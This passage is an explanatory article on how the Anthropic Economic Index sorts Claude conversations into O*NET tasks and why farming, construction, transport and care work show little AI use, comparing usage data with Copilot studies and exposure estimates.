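# Low AI Use in Physical Occupations: What the Anthropic Economic Index Shows

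## How the Index assigns conversations to occupations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, begun in February 2025, in which Anthropic sorts conversations with its AI model, Claude, by the job tasks they resemble. In the first report, software development and writing made up nearly half of all use, while farming, transport, construction and hands-on care hardly appeared.

Claude is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that takes in and produces text. Anthropic uses Claude to judge which task on a long government list each conversation most resembles. It does not know what most Claude users do for a living, so the Index is not a count of the programmers or roofers who use Claude. Most of the jobs that hardly appeared are physical occupations, meaning jobs whose main tasks require handling objects, machines, animals or people's bodies. Their low share may be unsurprising,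 since Claude works with text. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and the later reports keep its core.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation tend to break jobs into tasks, because a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest. Handa and colleagues trace the idea to David Autor and co-authors, who from 2003 modelled labour markets as collections of tasks that either a person or a machine could do. Debugging code and cutting hair are examples of such tasks. Autor later pointed out that a technology that removes one task can make workers more valuable at their other tasks, which raises demand for them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added that automation can create new tasks.

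*Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's model of the US economy in 2030, uses a nurse as an example. AI leaves some of the nurse's tasks unchanged, helps with some, automates others and adds a few new ones. The job title doesn't show these differences. For example, an LLM can draft a note about a patient but cannot turn the patient over in bed.

The list of tasks comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It contains nearly 20,000 task statements, each linked to at least one occupation. One programming task, for example, is modifying existing software to correct errors. The occupations belong to 22 major groups, such as Computer and Mathematical, Construction and Extraction, and Farming, Fishing, and Forestry. Many statements are general, and many closely resemble statements for other occupations, which causes problems later in the procedure. The list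 also describes existing American jobs, so it doesn't include new work that AI might create.

Using tasks as the unit makes it easier to distinguish usage, exposure and displacement. Usage is what people did with the AI. The Index reports it as a usage share, the percentage of sampled conversations that fall under a task or an occupational category. Exposure is the extent to which a technology could do or speed up a job's tasks, whether or not anybody uses it that way. It does not predict whether jobs will be lost. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published exposure estimates for LLMs in 2023, and Anthropic has since combined exposure and usage in a measure called observed exposure. Displacement means workers losing jobs, hours or openings because a technology does their tasks.

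None of the three can be inferred from the others, and Claude's logs record only usage. A hospital might forbid staff to paste records into a chatbot, in which case usage would be close to zero despite high exposure. A copywriter might use Claude all day and take on more clients as a result.

### Clio, the sorting tool

Anthropic sorts the conversations with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues built (*Clio*, 2024). People tell chatbots private things, and they send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. So Clio has Claude read the conversations and shows human analysts only aggregate results.

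Clio ordinarily builds its categories from the conversations themselves. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, for example of the task the user wanted done. A second model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. The k-means algorithm then groups descriptions with similar embeddings. Claude gives each group a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones.

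To protect privacy, Claude is instructed to leave out private details when it describes a conversation and when it summarises a group. Clio discards groups that draw on too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited the output for 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the finished groups.

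They also tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew in advance. Clio recovered the right broad category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good score, but the test was fairly easy. A guessing rate of 5% implies about twenty categories, whereas the Economic Index requires much finer distinctions, and artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones.

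### From a conversation to an occupation

Clio usually derives its categories from the conversations. For the Index, Handa and colleagues supplied the categories, one for each O\*NET task, but the list was too long to fit into a single request to Claude.

The researchers built a three-level tree of tasks, with 12 very broad tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and the 19,530 O\*NET statements at the bottom. They converted every statement into an embedding and used the embeddings to group the statements into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposed broader headings for each neighbourhood, and also looked at the nearest statements outside it to avoid missing or double-counting borderline cases. It then merged duplicate headings, assigned every statement to the best-fitting one and renamed the headings to match their contents. Repeating this process on the headings produced the top level.

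The hierarchy has 12 tasks at the top level, 474 in the middle and 19,530 at the bottom. These sizes follow a rule that keeps the ratio between one level and the next roughly constant; an exactly constant ratio would put 484 in the middle. Each heading therefore has about 40 entries beneath it on average. Claude can place a conversation by looking at three short lists, about 90 options in all, instead of searching nearly 20,000 tasks directly.

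Handa and colleagues used one million conversations from Claude.ai, the website and app where people chat with Claude. The conversations took place from 16 to 23 December 2024, and all came from users of the Free and Pro plans. The sample excluded business customers, both those on team and enterprise plans and those who reach Claude through their own software.

Before any sorting, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, screened out conversations that did not "possibly involve an occupational task." The bar was intentionally low, since a conversation only had to resemble part of some job, regardless of who was asking. Of the conversations that passed, 23% had nothing to do with work, and between 5% and 10% were coursework, depending on how strictly one counts. Most of the non-work conversations still matched a task in O\*NET. For example, a conversation in which someone plans their own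 meals counts towards dietitians, because dietitians plan meals for a living.

Claude then took each remaining conversation down the tree. If a user pasted in a program that kept crashing and asked for a fix, Claude would first choose the broad heading for information technology, then perhaps a middle heading about programming and debugging, and finally the O\*NET statement about modifying software to correct errors. At each level, it could reason for up to four sentences before choosing the single most relevant option. Because the search only moves down, a wrong choice at the top rules out the correct task. Many conversations could reasonably go under several tasks. Handa and colleagues tried allowing up to three per conversation, found much the same pattern, and reported the single-task results.

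After counting the conversations for each task, Handa and colleagues deleted any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 separate accounts, partly to protect privacy and partly because tiny counts are mostly noise. Fewer than a fifth of the O\*NET tasks appear in the results. A task may be missing because nobody brought it to Claude or because only a dozen people did.

The last step converts task counts into occupation counts. When O\*NET lists a task under several occupations, the Index splits the task's conversations equally among them, so a task with *n* conversations and *m* occupations adds *n*/*m* to each. An occupation's total is the sum of these amounts over all its surviving tasks.

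Suppose 1,000 conversations are assigned to the task of writing safety instructions for new staff, and four occupations, including roofing, share that task. The Index assigns 250 conversations to each occupation, even if office managers wrote all 1,000. Now suppose 14 people ask how to fit shingles around a chimney, a task that belongs only to roofers. The Index drops the task because it has fewer than 15 conversations, so none count toward roofing. With one more conversation, all 15 would count. The Index would also drop a task with 300 conversations if they came from only four accounts.

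Handa and colleagues add up the usage of the occupations in each of the 22 major groups and compare the group's share of usage with its share of American workers. Dividing the usage share by the workforce share gives a representation ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that the group is under-represented. For example, a group with 3% of the workers and 0.3% of the conversations would have a ratio of 0.1.

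### How often the sorting is right

Handa and colleagues checked 150 classified conversations by hand. They judged the label acceptable for 95.3% at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of single O\*NET tasks, where they rejected 21 labels.

With a sample of only 150 conversations, the true figure for single tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 92%. The standard was also lenient, since a label only had to be acceptable, not the best available. Anthropic's privacy policy let the researchers read only conversations on which users had sent feedback, and Handa and colleagues concede that these probably differ from ordinary use. Conversations about physical work are so scarce that the sample can have included only a few, so the check provides little evidence of how well Claude recognises a question about roofing or cattle.

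Handa and colleagues also ran a second, larger check that was more useful for the main finding. They took about 2.8 million conversations from 28 November to 18 December 2024, without screening them for occupational relevance. They had Clio group the conversations first, then matched whole groups, rather than single conversations, to O\*NET tasks. If both methods give the same results, the results probably do not depend on the details of the sorting. The table gives the lowest correlations they found between the two methods, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The Pearson figure compares the sizes of the shares, and the Spearman figure compares only their rank order.

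| What the two routes measured | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each major occupational group | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of each occupation | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Share of each task | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The two routes for assigning conversations agree very closely on major groups but poorly on single tasks. Handa and colleagues attribute the poor agreement mainly to O\*NET itself, which lists near-identical statements, such as those about troubleshooting computers, as separate tasks. The two routes can easily match the same conversation to different versions of what is nearly the same task. These mismatches mostly cancel out when the tasks are added up into large groups. As far as the sorting goes, then, the claim that construction or transport as a whole sees little AI use is well supported, but a ranking of tasks within roofing would deserve very little trust.

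Programmers might also have inflated their share by starting a new conversation for every bug. Handa and colleagues tested this by counting accounts instead of conversations, and the shares of the major groups barely changed.

### The later reports

Anthropic has published five more reports and changed what it collected in each. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sampled a million conversations from the 11 days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dropped the screen for occupational relevance, and added 630 categories that Clio had drawn from the conversations. The September 2025 edition, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, covered 4 to 11 August and added users' locations. It also included business use for the first time, with a million records from the API, the interface firms use to build Claude into software. Each API record is a single request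 and its answer, not a whole conversation. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), published in January 2026, used data from 13 to 20 November 2025, added subscribers to the more expensive Max plan, and began to label conversations in five new ways, including whether they were for work, coursework or personal use. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March report, sampled 5 to 12 February and added data on which Claude model people chose and how long they had held an account. The June 2026 report replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling, recorded what each conversation produced, such as a document or a piece of code, and linked usage to survey answers from about 9,700 people.

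## What usage records show about physical work, and what they miss

In the first report, based on data from December 2024, computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37.2% of conversations. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came second with 10.3%, largely because people ask Claude to write and edit. Farming, fishing and forestry accounted for 0.1%, according to the post announcing the Index (Anthropic, 2025).

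These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in each group. *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* (2025), the New York City Comptroller's study of AI and the city's jobs, uses Anthropic's public data to calculate representation ratios against US employment. The table gives its figures, except for the farming row, which uses the shares in Anthropic's chart.

| Occupational group | Share of conversations | Share of US workers | Representation ratio |
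|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 36.9% | 3.4% | 10.85 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 10.2% | 1.4% | 7.29 |
| Production | 2.9% | 5.8% | 0.50 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| Personal care and service | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.25 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 0.7% | 3.9% | 0.18 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.4% | 4.1% | 0.10 |
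| Healthcare support | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.06 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.5% | 8.7% | 0.06 |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| Transportation and material moving | 0.3% | 9.1% | 0.03 |

The eight groups from farming down employ about 36% of American workers and account for about 3% of the conversations, a combined ratio of 0.08. Production, which covers factory work, has a noticeably higher ratio, perhaps partly because it includes the people who program computer-controlled machine tools.

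Farming, the usual example of low AI use, accounts for only 0.1% of conversations, partly because it has only 0.3% of the counted workers. Its ratio of conversation share to worker share is about 0.33, ten times that of transport. Rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from 0.14 to 0.6. The ratio may also be too high because the official wage survey leaves out the self-employed and most farms, and the government's classification puts people who run their own farms under management. If the group really had 1% of workers, the same 0.1% of conversations would give a ratio of 0.1.

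The sources also disagree on farming's share of conversations. The New York City Comptroller's analysts left farming out of their table because they put its share at only 0.01%, which would make its ratio about 0.03, the same as transport's. But 0.01% would round to zero in Anthropic's chart, which shows a higher figure, so the two can't both be right, and Anthropic's is safer to use. Transport is a better example than farming because it has thirty times as many counted workers and rounding hardly affects its ratio.

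### Skills, pay and training

Handa and colleagues also checked which of O\*NET's 35 occupational skills Claude displayed in 500,000 conversations from January 2025. Installation, equipment maintenance and repairing were the rarest, while critical thinking, reading comprehension, programming and writing were among the most common. This is weaker evidence of low AI use in physical work than it may appear, because the classifier looked for skills in Claude's answers, and a chatbot cannot show skill at installing a boiler even when it is helping a heating engineer do so. Active listening was the second most common skill, probably because Claude often rephrases what people tell it and asks clarifying questions.

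AI use peaked among occupations in the upper quarter of the pay scale, such as programming, and was low at both extremes. Waiters and anesthesiologists were among the least represented occupations, and Anthropic gives shampooers and obstetricians as another low-paid and high-paid pair with low use. Physical work can be highly paid, since handling people's bodies is central to some of the best-paid jobs in medicine. However, Handa and colleagues suggest that regulation and restricted access to patient records may also hold down use in highly specialised work.

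They found a similar hump when they sorted occupations by Job Zone, O\*NET's five-point scale of how much preparation a job requires.

| Job Zone | Examples | Share of conversations | Share of occupations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, little or none | Dishwashers, baristas | 0.23% | 0.57% | 0.40 |
| 2, some | Security guards, tellers | 9.40% | 12.06% | 0.78 |
| 3, medium | Electricians, barbers | 16.50% | 17.63% | 0.94 |
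| 4, considerable | Sales managers, database administrators | 54.45% | 36.33% | 1.50 |
| 5, extensive | Pharmacists, lawyers | 19.43% | 33.41% | 0.58 |

These ratios are not comparable with the earlier ones because their baseline is the share of occupations, not of workers. An occupation with two thousand workers counts as much as one with two million. Job Zones are also a poor guide to whether work is physical. Zone 3, where usage is almost proportional, includes electricians and barbers but also many desk jobs, so its average hides the difference between physical and desk work.

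Looking at a single occupation avoids some of this averaging. Handa and colleagues found Claude use in 25% of physical therapists' tasks. People used it for tasks related to research and patient education, but the researchers found no one using it for hands-on treatment. They also found no use for instructing patients in home care, even though an LLM can explain exercises. So a task's absence from the usage records does not show that AI can't help with it.

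### What had changed by 2026

By February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks had fallen to 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. According to the March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, coding was moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which sends much of its traffic to Claude through the API. Use of Claude.ai was also becoming more varied. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

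The average value of a task also fell slightly, from $49.30 to $47.90, where Anthropic values each task at the hourly wage of the American workers who do it. Anthropic attributes the fall to coding leaving the site and to more personal questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. People who aren't plumbers can add a lower-wage task to the records by asking how to fix a dripping tap, so the lower average doesn't by itself show that manual workers have begun to adopt Claude.

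By February, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in each of about 49% of jobs, compared with 36% in the first report. The newer figure is cumulative and counts a task if it appeared in any of the samples, so it can only rise. It barely changed between November and February because nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier ones.

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic still found transport, food preparation and construction under-represented, even though its user base had broadened. Its most recent users brought lower-wage tasks than the early adopters, who were highly technical.

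### Which way the errors run

Several features of the records make physical workers' use of AI look lower than it is. Most obviously, the records all come from one company, Anthropic, which advertises Claude as a coding model and says it expects coding to be over-represented. Because the shares add up to 100%, every extra coding conversation lowers the share of everything else.

Removing computer and mathematical work from both the conversations and the workforce raises construction's ratio from 0.10 to about 0.15 and transport's from 0.03 to 0.05, so Claude's popularity with programmers accounts for only a small part of the gap. The calculation cannot correct for manual workers who prefer ChatGPT or another chatbot.

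Claude's replies were also text only, so some users turned to other tools for images. Handa and colleagues mention fashion designers, and a landscaper who wants to show a client the finished garden would also need an image generator. The records therefore miss some AI use in physical jobs, though probably not much, since most tasks in those jobs do not involve making pictures. They also do not include AI that works outside a chat window, such as the software in robots and driverless cars.

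The privacy threshold, which removes rarely seen tasks, could hide more use. In the first report, it left more than 15,000 O\*NET tasks with no recorded use. If these tasks had actually averaged two conversations each, they would account for more than 30,000 conversations, or about 3% of the million sampled, which is as much as the eight physical groups combined. Some of those conversations would belong to office jobs, but the threshold has the most effect where use is low, as it is in physical work.

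Leaving out business accounts may have hidden use by workers such as nurses or site managers whose employers pay for Claude. When Anthropic later added API traffic, it found a lot of coding, along with customer service, sales outreach and automated trading. This suggests the early exclusion mostly hid more office work, but API traffic comes from software that calls Claude, so it is poor evidence about staff who chat with Claude on an employer's account.

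Questions from amateurs, by contrast, inflate the figures for physical occupations. Handa and colleagues give the example of a request for a basic omelette recipe, which counts towards cooking occupations. Most recipe requests seem to come from people cooking at home. In the June 2026 data, Anthropic classified more than 80% of the conversations that produced recipes as personal, and recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. Food preparation made up only 0.5% of conversations, so the share from professional cooks may be very small. Questions about home repairs must inflate the construction and maintenance figures in the same way.

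Finally, a task label does not identify the user's job. When an electrician asks Claude to draft an invoice, the request is counted as office work. The records therefore understate how much electricians use AI, even though they correctly show no use for wiring. This kind of mismatch can be large. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude for many other tasks.

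These errors do not cancel out neatly, and nobody has measured most of them, but they would have to be very large to overturn the main result. Construction would need about ten times its recorded conversations to match its share of workers, and transport about thirty times. The invoice problem is more serious for claims about people than about tasks. The records are good evidence that people seldom use Claude for the main physical work in these jobs, but much poorer evidence that the workers themselves seldom use Claude.

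### Microsoft's Copilot records

Data from another company can help check whether these patterns are peculiar to Claude's users. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied American conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Their main sample had about 100,000 conversations. They used a second sample of the same size, in which users had rated an answer, to help judge how well Copilot did.

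Anthropic assigns each conversation a single task. Another study used an LLM to mark every match among O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations. It also separated the user's goal from the AI's action. If someone asks for help with a faulty printer, the user's goal is to fix a computer problem and the AI's action is to advise.

From these labels they calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. Only activities that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use count. Each adds *c* × *s* × *w* to the score, where *c* is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, *s* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and *w* is the activity's importance to the occupation. For example, an activity with *c* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.3 adds 0.12. The researchers summed these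 contributions separately for user goals and AI actions, then averaged the two totals.

Physical groups again scored near the bottom. Construction trades workers scored 0.07, agricultural workers 0.06, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04, compared with 0.29 for computer occupations and 0.38 for media and communication workers. The gap is much narrower than in the Claude data, where computer work had about a hundred times the ratio of construction, mainly because the Copilot score measures whether people use AI for an activity at all. Any activity above the 0.05% threshold counts as used, however popular it is.

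The score is low partly because Tomlinson and colleagues gave physical tasks less weight when they scored AI actions, on the assumption that a text-based AI cannot perform them. They did not reduce the weight of these tasks when they scored user goals, where the physical groups scored relatively higher. In food preparation and in installation, maintenance and repair, for instance, Copilot's role leaned towards helping with the work rather than doing it.

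The detailed scores also show that physical work only loosely predicts low applicability. Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges scored 0.30, slightly above computer occupations, and food and beverage servers scored 0.20, presumably because both groups talk to customers so much. Legal support workers, who mostly sit at desks, scored only 0.06. The employment-weighted correlation between score and wage across all occupations was just 0.13, which fits the Claude finding that pay is a poor guide to physical work.

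The Copilot study shares one weakness with the Index, because many people use a free chatbot at home and the researchers did not know anyone's job. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) largely excluded home users in a follow-up, *AI in the Enterprise*. They applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant that Microsoft sells with its office software. They estimate that 82% to 89% of its use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT.

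Counts and colleagues report the same tilt towards information work and away from physical work. Only 169 of the 332 work activities passed the 0.05% threshold. This result is less independent than it looks, because the product they studied naturally attracts people who work in Word and Outlook all day. Counts and colleagues themselves say the skew was expected.

Documenting and recording information made up a smaller share of Copilot use than the number of workers who do it would suggest. Nurses, drivers and maintenance technicians all keep records, so some of this shortfall may be in the paperwork attached to physical jobs, where an LLM could plausibly help.

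### Asking workers directly

Surveys can avoid the labelling problem by asking people what they do for a living. Counts and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, while 19% used it weekly and 8% daily. Those figures combine office and manual workers, but they show that most employees did not use AI regularly at work, so a roofer who never used a chatbot on the job was not unusual.

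Anthropic's survey, which began in April 2026, did record occupations. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Transport, food preparation and construction workers were under-represented, just as their tasks were in the sessions. The survey is the best available evidence on whether many electricians and drivers use Claude for office tasks such as invoices. If they did, they should have appeared in the survey under their own occupations, as managers did.

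The survey probably still undercounts workers in physical jobs. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but people chose whether to answer, and the analysis dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. A care worker who asked Claude two questions in those weeks would not count. The survey also reached only people who already used Claude, so it cannot show what proportion of care workers or roofers use AI.

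## How usage compares with the estimates of Eloundou et al.

Usage data show that people seldom use Claude for physical tasks, but they don't show whether an LLM could help with those tasks. That requires an estimate of what LLMs could do that doesn't depend on usage. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published the standard estimate in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023).

### Scoring tasks by time saved

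Eloundou and colleagues asked whether an LLM could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task, without a drop in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Each task got one of three labels:

- **E0:** an LLM could not halve the time.
- **E1:** an LLM alone could halve it.
- **E2:** an LLM could halve it only with extra software, such as a tool that searches a company's files. This label also covers tasks that need image tools.

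Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill using OpenAI's best model of the time, which could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. In one of the worked examples in their instructions, an inspector's task of adjusting, cleaning and repairing equipment got E0 because more than half of it requires hands. Tasks with a lot of in-person interaction also got E0, including much hands-on care.

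An occupation's score is β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks with those labels. If 20% of a job's tasks are E1 and 30% are E2, β is 0.35. E2 tasks get half weight to account for the cost of building the extra software.

Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric. The human raters were annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and the researchers, who labelled the activities that clearly required physical effort or dexterity. These raters knew LLMs well, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they came from a narrow range of occupations. People and GPT-4 chose the same label for 66% of tasks. For 82%, they agreed on whether the task was exposed at all, which is the distinction that matters most for physical work.

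The best-known result is that about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how much weight E2 tasks get. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but up to 49% have half or more exposed if E2 tasks count in full.

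For 34 occupations, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. These occupations are nearly all manual and include stonemasons, roofers' helpers, agricultural equipment operators, dishwashers, short-order cooks and motorcycle mechanics. Occupations entered through an apprenticeship had an average β of only 0.04. Barbers scored fairly high, which is surprising. Eloundou and colleagues attribute this to ignoring how important each task is to the job. For example, a barber's bookkeeping counted as much as cutting hair.

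β measures time saved, not jobs lost, and it does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. It also reflects the LLMs of early 2023. Later models can read much longer documents and search the web, so some tasks that once needed extra software no longer do. Nor does a score of zero mean that an LLM is useless for a task. If a plumber looks up a boiler's fault code with a chatbot and saves ten minutes on a two-hour repair, the repair still scores zero.

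### Where predictions and usage differ

Handa and colleagues compared their first usage data with the 80% estimate. They found Claude use in at least 10% of the tasks of about 57% of occupations, and suggested that usage might be moving towards the estimate. But the estimate is a share of workers, while the usage figure is a share of occupations and leaves out tasks below the Index's minimum count. The 23-point difference therefore does not measure how far adoption has to go.

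By the human ratings, β rises from 0.06 for jobs that need little or no preparation to 0.47 for jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, then falls slightly to 0.43 for jobs that need the most preparation. Claude use also peaked in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, but it fell much more steeply in jobs that need more preparation.

Healthcare may explain some of that steeper fall, since Handa and colleagues found less use there than Eloundou and colleagues had predicted. One fully exposed task is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. An LLM could plausibly speed this up, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal restrictions and the need for a person to check the result are likely reasons.

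Science, by contrast, had more use than estimated. Eloundou and colleagues found lower exposure in jobs that rely heavily on scientific skills, but Handa and colleagues saw noticeably more scientific use than this finding implied. Students' questions may have added to this use, and the raters in the earlier study may have underestimated what LLMs would soon be able to do in science.

Healthcare and construction therefore have low usage for different reasons. People do many healthcare tasks without AI even though the raters judged them feasible for AI, while the raters found few such tasks in construction.

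### Observed exposure

In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined β with Claude's usage records. Their measure, observed exposure, is meant to capture how much of a job LLMs could speed up and are already speeding up at work. A task counts as covered if it passes two tests:

1. Eloundou and colleagues rated it 0.5 or 1, so an LLM could at least halve the time.
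2. It appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, including use through other companies' software.

A covered task gets a weight of 1 if its use is fully automated (people hand the task over to Claude) and 0.5 if it is augmentative (they work on it with Claude). Each task adds *w* × *c* × *a* to the job's score, where *w* is the share of working time spent on the task, *c* is 1 if the task is covered and 0 otherwise, and *a* is the weight.

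The table works this through for two invented jobs.

| Job and task | Share of time | β | Work-related Claude use | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing clerk: answer routine emails | 40% | 1 | Automated | 40 points |
| Billing clerk: write reports | 30% | 1 | Augmentative | 15 points |
| Billing clerk: match payments to invoices | 20% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Billing clerk: sort paper post | 10% | 0 | None | 0 |
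| Roofer: strip and lay roofing | 85% | 0 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Roofer: write estimates | 10% | 1 | Augmentative | 5 points |
| Roofer: order materials | 5% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 0 |

The clerk has an observed exposure of 55% and a time-weighted β of 80%. For the roofer, the figures are 5% and 12.5%. The roofer's observed exposure would stay at 5% even if thousands of roofers began asking Claude how to lay shingles, because that task has a β of zero, and tasks with a β of zero never count as covered.

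Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involved judgment calls, such as how much use to require and how much extra weight to give automation. They report that other reasonable choices barely changed the ranking of jobs.

### The gap between theory and use

In computer and mathematical occupations, LLMs could theoretically speed up 94% of the work, but observed exposure is only 33%. Individual jobs can have much higher exposure than their group. Computer programmers have the highest at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry workers at 67.1%, according to The Decoder.

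The gap between 94% and 33% overstates the difference, partly because observed exposure gives augmentative use only half weight. If people used Claude for every feasible computer task but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would be 47%. The 94% also seems to give full weight to tasks that need extra software. β gives those tasks half weight, and no occupation had a β above 84% under the human ratings. Under GPT-4's ratings the fifth-highest β was 95%, so a whole group of occupations could hardly average 94% on that measure.

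At the other end, 30% of workers are in jobs with an observed exposure of zero. They include cooks, motorcycle mechanics, dishwashers, bartenders and lifeguards. People in these jobs may still use Claude, since zero means only that none of the job's tasks passed both tests.

Counting occupations instead of workers changes the result a lot. *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, an unsigned tally of Anthropic's public data, puts 411 of 756 occupations (54%) at zero, so the occupations at zero must employ fewer workers than average. If the same is true of the first usage data, counting workers would raise the 57% figure from Handa and colleagues.

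Massenkoff and McCrory show construction and farming only in a chart, without printed values, and published readings of the chart differ slightly. Nitchen's *The Biggest Lie in AEC Right Now*, in a newsletter for the building industry, puts construction's theoretical exposure at around 15% and its observed exposure at about 2%. The magazine Man of Many reports current exposure of 18% for construction and 25% for farming and fishing, but these are evidently the theoretical values. Observed exposure in farming is probably far lower, since so few conversations involve farming tasks.

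If Nitchen's reading is about right, observed exposure in construction is roughly an eighth of the theoretical figure, compared with about a third in computer work. So construction has fewer tasks that an LLM could speed up, and people also use Claude for a smaller share of them. Those tasks presumably include estimates, schedules and site records. Some of the shortfall may come from the usage threshold.

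### How independent the agreement is

Both β and observed exposure rank manual work lowest. As the roofer's score showed, this ranking is partly built into how observed exposure is calculated, so it cannot independently confirm β.

The raw usage data provide a fairer test because they include tasks with a β of zero. Across four of Anthropic's reports, tasks with a β of 1 accounted for 68% of usage, tasks with a β of 0.5 for 29%, and tasks with a β of zero for 3%. Roughly half of all O\*NET tasks have a β of zero, so they would account for about half of usage if β were unrelated to it. The gap is strong evidence that the 2023 ratings predicted which tasks people would bring to a chatbot.

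The 3% is a small share of total usage, but it is about as large as the combined share of the eight physical groups in the first report. Some of it may come from people asking for advice on repairs or building work. Observed exposure excludes all of it, so the measure may omit a good part of the small amount of AI use in physical work.

AI models also helped to label both sides of the comparison, GPT-4 the tasks and Claude the conversations. If both models tend to associate LLMs with written tasks, the estimates and the usage data would agree partly for that reason. Claude might, for example, classify an electrician's question about a wiring plan as drafting documents. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) cites some evidence of this kind of error. In research by Bick and colleagues, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to editing written material, but only 1.6% of workers are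 in occupations that include that task.

Shared bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. The human raters also found no exposed tasks in the 34 occupations at the bottom, before Anthropic had published any usage data.

Yin and Ogut raise the separate problem that observed exposure partly reflects who uses Claude. It follows β closely in computer, business and office work, but falls below β in personal care, food preparation and transport, where Claude has few users. They warn that a low score can reflect limited access or slow adoption, even where an LLM could help. This problem affects the scores for paperwork and planning in physical jobs more than those for the physical tasks, which also score zero on β.

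### Which measure tracks job projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. Massenkoff and McCrory compared its projections for 2024 to 2034 with both observed exposure and β. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. An occupation with 75% observed exposure, the figure for programmers, would on average have projected growth about 4.5 points lower than an occupation at zero. β alone showed no such correlation.

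One likely reason is that β barely separates computer work from office work, with theoretical figures of 94% and 90%, while BLS expects employment in the two groups to move in opposite directions. BLS projected that office and administrative jobs would fall by 3.9% from 2024 to 2034. In its newer projections for 2025 to 2035, computer and mathematical jobs grow by 7%, compared with nearly 4% for all occupations, according to TechInformed. BLS expects demand for AI systems to create some of those computer and mathematical jobs.

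Some occupations with low exposure are still projected to shrink. In the 2024 to 2034 projections, farming, fishing and forestry shrink by 2.5% and production by 1.1%, while building cleaning and maintenance grows by 2.0%. Many factors besides LLMs affect these jobs.

The correlation only weakly supports using observed exposure to predict job losses. The projections are forecasts rather than outcomes, and Massenkoff and McCrory themselves note that past official forecasts added little to a simple extension of existing trends. In making its projections, BLS also used exposure scores by Felten and colleagues, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify occupations that generative AI was likely to affect.

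The link between exposure and projected growth also depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut rebuilt the measure and weighted each occupation by its share of American workers instead of its share of conversations. Before this adjustment, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, went with 0.70 points less projected growth. Afterward it went with 0.38 points less, a drop of about 45%. The most exposed jobs had included statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries, but after the adjustment they were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The size of the drop may be different for the published measure, because Yin and Ogut describe it as weighting tasks by their share of conversations, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory describe a threshold that a task either passes or fails.

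### The official exposure categories

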